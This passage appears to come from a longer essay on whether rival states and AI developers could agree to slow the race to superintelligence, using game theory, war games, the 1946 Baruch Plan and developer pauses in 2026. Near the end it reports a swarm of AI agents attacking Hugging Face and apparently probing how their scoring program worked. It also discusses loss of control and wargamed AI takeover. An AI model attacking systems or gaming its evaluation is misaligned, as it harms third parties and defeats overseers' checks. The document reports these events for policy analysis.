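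*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that an American halt would hand China the advantage. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it does not show what either country would do if it were confident that the other would stop too.

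In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, each side will cooperate if it is confident that the others will. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the others to stay will stay too, because a share of a stag is better than a hare, but one who suspects that they will leave does better to go after a hare first. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to hunt the stag and also for everyone to hunt hares, and which of these occurs depends on what the hunters expect of each other.

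Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody built it and would build it only because it expected the other to. They start from the assumptions of people who favour racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. But an AI that could defeat every army on earth would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It would have to improve extremely fast to outrun all rivals, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. Its military power would also raise the risks of a coup at home and a pre-emptive attack from abroad.

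Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their explanation.) With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do.

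The demands on an agreement depend on which dilemma the parties are in. In a trust dilemma, they mainly need a way to see that the others are holding back. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a credible promise to cooperate if the other side does could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would want to cheat even if it were certain that nobody else was cheating, so the agreement also has to punish violations or reward compliance enough to remove that incentive.

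### How dangerous does the race have to look?

The comparison that separates the two dilemmas is between winning a race that the other side has left and not having a race at all. Take two equal states, and let each value its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0 and mutual restraint at one half. (These values are invented.) Racing ends in disaster with probability p, and a disaster is worth −C. A state that races alone can expect

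(1 − p) − pC

Mutual restraint is better if this is less than one half. At a 15% risk, C must be above about 2.3, so the gap between defeat and disaster must be more than twice the gap between victory and defeat. C must be above 9 at a 5% risk and above 49 at a 1% risk.

A government that thinks of disaster as human extinction might accept even the last of these figures. When discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind, so for him C was enormous. A government that thinks of disaster as an expensive accident, or sees a rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction, would need to believe in a much higher risk.

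In this example, a state never gains by stopping alone, however large C is. If the other side is going to race anyway, disaster is just as likely with one racer as with two, and joining in gives the state a half share in the chance of victory. Fear of losing control can therefore make both states want a pact without making either willing to stop first. That changes if a second racer makes disaster more likely, for instance by forcing the first to hurry, because staying out then reduces the danger.

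Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma differently, by assuming that states want security rather than dominance. Victory then has no value beyond the safety it brings. If it is worth no more than mutual restraint, any real danger makes restraint better. But some people calling for a race want more than security. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. A leader also may not fear everything that endangers the country. Citizens have reason to dread an AI that would let one person rule without them, but that person might want it for that reason.

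The most obvious reply to Katzke and Futerman is that leaders may think the risk is small. In one of their own examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, despite the danger to humanity. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision. But if the US government put the risk of losing control at 1%, it would have to be more than 99% sure that China was holding back, and it is hard to imagine inspections good enough to provide that assurance.

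The situation also stops being a trust dilemma if just one government wants to win and is sure it can control what it builds. That government will race whatever the other does, and the other will see this and race too, however frightened it is. Getting the two governments to agree on the size of the danger may matter as much as getting them to trust each other.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, also finds that the case for cooperation depends on the dangers of AGI. Its models of the race allow for cooperation once they include existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

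### A leader who pauses and a laggard who does not

In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose either to pause or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, how bad the states think losing control would be, and how certain they are that superintelligence is feasible.

When both states think a catastrophe would do little harm, they race, and the temptation is strongest when they are nearly level. When they think the harm would be very great, both pause without needing to trust each other, because neither wants to run the risk even if the other does. Between these extremes, the states face a trust dilemma in some cases, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because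 it sees a small chance to overtake and isn't frightened enough to pass it up, which resembles the gambling laggard described by Stafford and colleagues.

Lowering the value of victory, for instance by sharing what the winner gains, makes a mutual pause possible even when rivals see less danger in racing. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built has a similar effect, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Agreement may therefore be harder during an intelligence explosion. New evidence would make governments surer that superintelligence was within reach, which in this model pushes them towards racing. The same evidence might also frighten them more, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

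The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, though typical estimates for human extinction are nearer 5%. They acknowledge that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is rising. They cite open letters from leading scientists and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Public worry can influence a government, but it is weak evidence of what a president or general secretary believes. Two of the preprint's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban. This may have influenced their optimism about where opinion is heading, though it does not affect the mathematics.

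### What people do when they play it out

Models assume that governments calculate well, whereas war games make people decide with little time and poor information. RAND runs a series called Infinite Potential, in which players spend two hours responding to a crisis involving *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions over about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry.

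The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario, in which players advise the American president. They first receive intelligence that China has decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for direct support.

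Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if those meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they meant different things by AGI.

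This is close to what the models predict, and it is some evidence that informed people reason about the danger and the prize in this way. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agreement would follow. All the players advised one side, and China's decision to race was scripted. An adviser who recommends an entente in a two-hour exercise does not have to get it past Congress or find out whether China is interested.

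RAND has also used the format for other emergencies. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four other sessions, in which players acted as a committee of the president's most senior security advisers dealing with a robot insurgency. These games are mainly about handling a disaster after it has started, so they are less relevant to whether rivals would hold back beforehand.

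In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, players act for the United States and China and for developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Katzke and Futerman report that runners-up in the game regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The state that is behind has no treaty to guarantee its independence once the leader deploys its AI, so it can see an attack as self-defence. The game's results are a reason to take seriously the risk that a race could end in war, though players may attack more readily when nobody can die.

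The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a similar exercise in which one player acts for the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so they may or may not be misaligned. In one session, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the worried and competent government was China's, which wanted to prevent both a catastrophe and American dominance. China turned out to have much less leverage than the United States, and the AIs won easily. The organisers had decided in advance which government would be alarmed, so the sessions are evidence about what a willing government might achieve, not about how likely any government is to be willing.

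## Does a local take-off make agreement easier or harder?

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, worried governments did far better when they had plenty of leverage than when they had little. A local take-off would put most of the leverage in one place. Whether that helps depends largely on what the agreement is for. A leader can slow down without asking anyone's permission, so a big lead makes caution easier. But a leader that needs nothing from the others has little reason to share power with them, and the others can anticipate this.

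Long before today's AI companies existed, people argued about whether regulation could slow research towards human-level software. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes how sceptics replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and how some pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The paper discusses where that comparison misleads. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison further and concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from nuclear treaties, but would also find it harder.

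### What a large lead makes easier

Any one of ten evenly matched developers can spoil a deal by refusing to join. But if one developer is far ahead, the others matter much less for a while, and a regulator can concentrate on one company's management and data centres. The usual argument against national rules, that they would let a foreign rival win, is also weaker when the nearest foreign rival is far behind.

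A leader also has more room to be careful. In the 2013 race model, how cautious a leader can be and still win rises in step with its lead. But for a real developer, even an enormous lead in capability may allow only a short pause. If the leader stops and a rival four months behind continues along the same path, the rival will catch up in four months, however much progress those months represent. The pause would be longer if the rival had less hardware, and the leader's AI might do years' worth of safety research during it, if people could trust the results.

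Shulman and Armstrong suggest another benefit. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to make everyone follow safety rules and take the later steps slowly. That might well prevent a disaster, but it would be coordination by force, and the rest of the world would have to hope that those powers had good intentions.

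Having one place to regulate also helps less if the government there doesn't want to regulate. A government that sees a domestic company about to overtake every other country may prefer to use the lead. Even a government that wanted to restrain the company would depend on it for most of the relevant expertise.

### What it makes harder

Countries usually bargain because each can give or withhold something the other wants. A large enough lead could remove the leader's reason to bargain. Shulman and Armstrong contrast such a lead with one in drones, which a state that is slightly behind can offset with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They doubt that any single generation of technology would give a decisive advantage over the one before it. But an intelligence explosion could open a gap of many generations, which they think would be much more likely to let the leader safely disarm rivals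 that have nuclear weapons.

Rivals who expect a local take-off have a strong reason to speed up, or to stop the leader while they still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will threaten sabotage. The leader's own government has reasons to take control of the most capable systems, if only to keep them away from others. Each of these reactions makes calm negotiation harder, and they can begin well before anyone has an overwhelming lead.

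Agreement is also harder because AI research is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable plants, whereas Shulman and Armstrong point out that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. Checking an agreement could therefore require very intrusive monitoring. Violations are usually punished after they are discovered, but a violator that had secretly started an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand sanctions by the time anyone imposed them.

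All of this assumes that a lead in AI would bring great power over everyone else. *Against Racing to AGI*, which argues for international cooperation, questions whether winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely. A leader that still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, or still fears nuclear retaliation, has to bargain. A company or country could be years ahead in software and still depend on others, so how local the take-off is matters less than whether the leader could do without everyone else.

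### Why a promise may not outlast the balance of power

War destroys things that the two sides could otherwise divide, so there is normally a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, so they can misjudge what the other side will accept. The second is the *commitment problem*: both sides can see a good deal, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority could enforce the deal.

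A worked case shows how this happens. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Fearon's model. A leader and a rival bargain over a prize worth 1 in every period, which might stand for influence over world affairs. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The rival now has a 50% chance of winning, and a war would cost it the equivalent of 0.2 per period. Both sides value a gain in the next period at 0.9 of the same gain today, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, in total. For the rival, fighting now is worth

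(0.5 − 0.2)/0.1 = 3

The most the leader can offer the rival for keeping the peace today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the leader is stronger and sets the terms. It will offer the rival just enough to stop it from fighting, so the rival can count only on what it would get from a war then.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning will fall to 45%. A later war would then be worth (0.45 − 0.2)/0.1 = 2.5 to the rival, or 2.25 in today's terms. Adding today's prize of 1 makes peace worth 3.25, so the rival doesn't attack. But if its chance will fall to 5%, it would expect to lose more than it gained from a later war, so the leader need not offer it anything. Peace is then worth only 1, and the rival attacks now.

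Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, which would be worth 5 to each. The leader may sincerely want to promise it, but both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. Neither side has misjudged anything or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state doesn't have to expect an attack. It fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later.

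### Speed and the leader's own cost of war

The danger depends on how suddenly the rival loses strength as well as on how much it loses. Suppose its chance of winning falls from 50% to 43%, then to 35%, 26% and finally 5%. The leader can keep the peace throughout. It has to hand over nearly all of the prize in the first three periods and 60% of it in the fourth, because the rival could still fight. After that it can keep everything. The rival ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden fall, but attacking is never better for it than waiting one more period. A take-off slow enough to allow repeated bargaining could therefore avoid a war that a sudden one would cause, though it might still leave the rival with nothing.

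In Fearon's model, the stronger side takes everything it can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a stronger state could credibly promise to give. It will never accept less than it could get by fighting, but it could let the rival have the rest. Suppose that war would cost the leader 0.2 per period too. With a 95% chance of victory, fighting would be worth (0.95 − 0.2)/0.1, or 7.5, to the leader, which leaves up to 2.5 of the total of 10 for the rival. Peace could then be worth 3.25 to the rival again, even though its chance of winning had fallen to 5%.

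Whether the rival would get that much depends on who sets the terms. If the leader would lose less than about 0.17 per period from the destruction of war, even its most generous credible promise is too small, and the rival does better to attack at once. A leader that could disarm its rivals almost without risk would be in this position. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

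The leader's nuclear retaliation might raise the rival's cost of war above 0.4 per period. Attacking now would then be worth less than 1, so the rival would do better to accept today's whole prize, however weak it will become. That would prevent a war but leave the rival at the leader's mercy afterwards. The rival's own nuclear weapons protect it better, because they make war very damaging for the leader, but only until the leader can neutralise them.

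*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is close to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war. A rival would attack only if it noticed the lead in time, believed that the lead would become decisive, and thought that an attack would work. In 1914, German leaders were more willing to risk a war because they feared that Russia would soon be too strong, but Fearon doubts that this fear could have caused the war by itself.

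The commitment problem is much less severe between two companies in the same country, because a court can make a company honour a contract, even with a competitor it has left far behind. But if a developer could use its AI to defy or capture its own government, its promises would be no more reliable than those of a dominant state.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

One reason to agree now is that nobody yet knows who would win from a local take-off. Bostrom makes this argument in the part of *Superintelligence* on collaboration. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to that part, summarises him as saying that collaboration should begin while the parties don't know who will benefit most. It should bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict and a fairer outcome. The drawback is that few people consider the project important enough to negotiate about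 at such an early stage.

Developers who don't know which of them will win have a reason to agree to share, much as people facing a risk have a reason to buy insurance. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of ending up with everything, and each values a share x of the outcome at √x. A quarter of everything is then worth half as much as all of it, which reflects the fact that extra wealth and power matter less to someone who already has plenty. The winner-take-all gamble has an expected value of 0.5 to each developer, while a guaranteed half share is worth about 0.71, so both should sign an agreement to split the outcome equally.

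If one side becomes 90% sure that it will win, it will refuse anything below an 81% share. Its rival, with a 10% chance, would accept as little as 1%, so a deal is still possible, but a very unequal one. A side that is certain it will win has no self-interested reason to share.

Agreement is even harder when both sides are confident. If each developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. Early agreement therefore requires the parties to realise how little they know, but leaders of AI companies have a reputation for expecting to win. The insurance may also be worth less than the square root suggests. *Superintelligence 28* notes that people might value extra resources more highly in future, for example if resources could buy them more time to enjoy things.

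For the earliest stage, Bostrom suggests a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in service of widely shared ethical ideals. Almost anyone can endorse this, because it leaves open who has to give up what. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes a more demanding norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion. Under this norm, a company or country would commit a grave violation by starting an explosion on its own, unless another had already started one or a majority of other nations agreed. This would give rivals a common standard for protest. But the exception for someone else's explosion would be dangerous if explosions were hard to detect. A government could start one because it wrongly believed a rival already had, or use that claim as an excuse.

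*Project Ideas* also proposes what it calls "dubiously enforceable promises". The US Congress, for instance, could pass a law promising never to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, whether by force or by superhuman persuasion. It could also promise other nations a say in how AI develops, and a default way to divide future resources. Such a law might help, since officials and soldiers could cite it when refusing an order. But it would protect foreigners less if AI replaced those officials and soldiers, and Congress could repeal it.

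An early agreement, in other words, can get parties to sign who would refuse later. It doesn't by itself make the eventual winner comply.

### Which remedies would bind a much stronger leader

*Benefit sharing* means that the winner gives others part of its gains. The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. Under it, AI developers would commit to donating part of their profits if those profits reached an extraordinary level, set as a percentage of world output. Signing costs a developer little today, since most will never make that much money. A court could enforce the commitment as an ordinary contract as long as the developer remained subject to the law.

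There is no such court between countries, but generosity might be cheap for the leader. If its economy grew to 100 times the size of today's world economy, 1% of it would match everything the world now produces, so even mild goodwill could make everyone rich. But a rival that fears subjugation wants more than an income, particularly one that the leader can cut off at any time. Benefit sharing could persuade companies and small countries to accept a local take-off, but it seems unlikely to persuade a great power.

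*Joint ownership* tries to prevent any single party from having the lead by having several governments build advanced AI together. Bostrom's version needs almost unattainable security, with the project nearly cut off from the world. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, objects that such a secretive project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog. A reader of the same guide worried that a large international team would write bad software, and suggested that one small team build the AI while outside teams study its work and look for flaws.

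The host country is the weak point of a shared project, because if all the hardware is there, the host could seize it together with the AI. The other members' shares in the project would not help them much then. They would be safer if each held a copy of the model and enough hardware to run it, because a seizure would give the host nothing the others lacked.

*Access* can mean letting rivals send questions to the leader's AI, which the leader can stop at any time. It can also mean giving rivals the weights and enough chips to run them, which is much harder to take back. This second kind changes the parties' relative strength, so it doesn't depend on the leader's later goodwill.

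This approach has good theoretical support. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) finds that, in a model where both sides have complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. States do this when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Fearon also points out that a rising state may want to limit its own strength or transfer some of it, because this can prevent an attack. For this reason, nineteenth-century European states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains.

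AI is only partly suited to such trades. Governments can count chips and move them, but they can't take a discovery back from people who have made it, and a small advantage in software could soon grow again. Sharing also lets more parties run dangerous systems and narrows the leader's margin, which in the race models often leaves less room for caution. A transfer meant to prevent domination could therefore speed up the race unless the parties also limited the pace of development.

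A *veto* would let rivals forbid certain steps, such as training a far more capable model. A veto that exists only in a treaty is a promise the leader could break. It is stronger when the rivals control something physical, like a part the data centres can't run without. Even then, it lasts only until the leader finds a substitute, and a leader with millions of AI researchers might find one quickly.

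Rivals also have to be careful about what they give up in return, because a rival that halts its own research while the leader continues will be in a worse position in every later negotiation. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands. The Finns refused, and war followed. Fearon recounts that they refused partly because they feared Stalin would use the advantage he gained from the islands to demand more.

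Agreements are safer when both sides give up or share a little at a time. Powell discusses a model in which states bargain over territory that affects their military strength, and they never fight if every small concession changes the balance only slightly. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, then in Powell's version a single concession would have to shift the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain between patient states. But gradual exchange takes time, and a fast take-off could shift the balance by more than 25 points between two meetings.

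### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In that period, its government seriously considered giving up its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for what it suggests about later technologies such as AI.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had raised concerns about a post-war arms race earlier, with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August, about a year before Hiroshima. Neither leader followed his advice to approach the Soviet Union. Doing so would have been the best chance of an agreement before the bomb existed, although the United States was already far ahead.

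In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted the plan that became the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants, while countries would be free to pursue the harmless uses. Anyone who found a national enrichment plant would know it was a violation without having to work out its purpose. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, and therefore depended on the Soviet Union's willingness to cooperate.

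The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. Williams (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary, which is fair, since the only country with the bomb was offering to give it up.

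Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply a few days later. He wanted to keep the veto, and he proposed to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before introducing controls. This reversed the order of steps in Baruch's plan, under which the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and trust them to disarm later. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its advantage first and trust a closed dictatorship to submit to inspection afterwards.

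The United Nations commission approved a version of the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The order of the steps was only one reason for the failure, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests all over the world, and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. This is also only one case, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. It illustrates the commitment problem well but can't show that solving that problem would have been enough to reach an agreement.

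Encouragingly, a radical idea became policy only ten months after Hiroshima, when Baruch gave his speech, though even that might be too slow in an intelligence explosion. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical schemes like this can attract broad support, even from people who normally think in terms of national power, but that the support can be fragile and cynical.

### Where the likeness to AI breaks down

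The United States in 1946 was less dominant than a leader in AI might be. It had only a handful of bombs, and it would probably have had to fight an enormous war to keep its monopoly. In Fearon's model, it was the side about to lose strength, so it had a reason to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, but the scale of the war was a powerful reason not to. Shulman and Armstrong think that the leader in a fast intelligence explosion could make its monopoly permanent with far less money and far fewer deaths. That would remove one of the main reasons the American monopoly ended peacefully.

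The value of additional nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The Soviet Union could accept being behind in 1949 because a few bombs already gave it much of what it needed. A country with less capable AI than its rivals might not be able to rely on that.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, it is already an important part of the economy, and inspectors would find it harder to track than uranium and missile sites. Accidents with AI may also be harder to prevent than accidents with bombs. The danger is less obvious to anyone who hasn't thought about it, whereas by 1946 people had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima. But Zaidi and Dafoe also judged in 2021 that the great powers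 knew more about each other, and had less directly opposed interests, than in the 1940s. The risk of losing control of AI could help as well, because even the leader has reason to fear that its own AI will turn against it, which the United States did not have to fear from its bombs in 1946.

### Small or large, visible or hidden

The prospects for agreement depend on how large the lead is and on whether rivals can see it:

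| | Visible lead | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Both sides have something to trade, but feel strong pressure to hurry | Both could gain from insurance, but neither knows whether the other is racing |
| Large | The leader can pause alone, but rivals may act before it is too late | Rivals have no chance to bargain until the leader chooses to tell them |

A small, visible lead offers the best chance of a negotiated slowdown, because neither side can dictate terms and a promise made today will probably still suit both in a few months. But either side can pull ahead of the other by cutting corners, so a limit on pace has to apply to both from the same time.

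When a lead is small and hidden, the parties come closest to not knowing who will win, and that uncertainty makes insurance attractive. Each may also imagine that its rival is well ahead and hurry to catch up. They could still agree to share the gains, but they would need much better information before agreeing to slow down together.

A leader with a large, visible lead can choose to give up some of it for safety without waiting for a treaty. The risk of an attack is highest while the lead is still growing, because rivals can see what is coming and may still be able to stop it. If the leader wants to avoid an attack, it has to give rivals real strength early, such as hardware and copies of its models. Once the leader has finished pulling ahead, the risk may be lower because its rivals have lost their bargaining power.

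A large, hidden lead is the worst case for agreement, though it may be the calmest. Rivals won't attack over a lead they don't know about, but they can't ask for safeguards either. Only the leader's own staff can demand them, or its government if someone tells it about the lead. The possibility of a hidden lead also does harm in the other three situations, because a government that can't rule one out may race or strike on a false alarm.

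Frontier developers currently have small leads that outsiders can largely see, since the developers sell their best models and others test them. If developers began to keep those models for their own research, their leads would become harder to see at about the time they could start to grow.

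## Could AI developers hold back together?

The frontier developers were fairly well placed to negotiate a slowdown in 2026, because their leads were small and rivals could largely see them. Several developers did hold something back that year, mostly independently of one another. Restraint is unilateral when a developer stops because its own systems misbehave. It is parallel when a rival also stops in the same month for its own reasons, and either can start again regardless of what the other does. Restraint is coordinated only when one developer holds back because another has bound itself to do so.

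### Promises made in advance

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

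In the 2013 race model, fewer teams and less enmity each usually reduce the risk, and this clause would bring about both. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it would not have to consider the question if it thought it was ahead. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped the idea from its new principles. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Sharing it would address the concentration of power but would not slow development.

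From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pausing if it could not meet those requirements. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. The newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

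Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats one executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." That reasoning is sound unless having one fewer developer in the race would have reduced the pressure to hurry, or Anthropic's example would have led the others to slow down.

The critics' main complaint was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Rivals will only hold back in return for a promise they believe, so a company that withdraws a promise when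 it becomes hard to keep makes its next one less credible.

Yet Anthropic did hold back in the same months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The company's formal pledge was a poor guide to whether it would hold back.

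In June Anthropic made a different kind of offer, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because one rival will never slow down. A conditional promise suits a trust dilemma, but requiring every rival to join lets any one of them block the slowdown. An offer that took effect once the three or four largest developers had joined would be harder to dismiss.

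### A summer of separate pauses

The US government imposed some of the restraint in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could evidently hold back two competitors, but these measures limited who could use the models, not how fast the companies trained new ones.

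Then, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their shared board. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were requesting future mechanisms and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at the start, including those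 of chief executives and chief scientists, and the number later passed 1,300. The programmer Willison lists Pachocki, Amodei and Clark among the signatories.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took the letter as a sign that no single company could risk slowing down alone. The letter fits a trust dilemma just as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games the competitors would welcome a constraint that bound them all. The letter does show that many people inside competing companies wanted to be bound, and nobody could say the same of the Soviet and American governments in 1946.

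OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training and testing in August. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

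Both companies were reacting to their own accidents, and neither made its restart depend on the other. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its large training run resumed. Two rivals can evidently become cautious at the same time when both are alarmed, but each stops being cautious once its own alarm passes.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

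Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is meant to make the later limits checkable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted companies to start on joint standards voluntarily, because laws take time.

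Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would hide a developer's lead without slowing its research.

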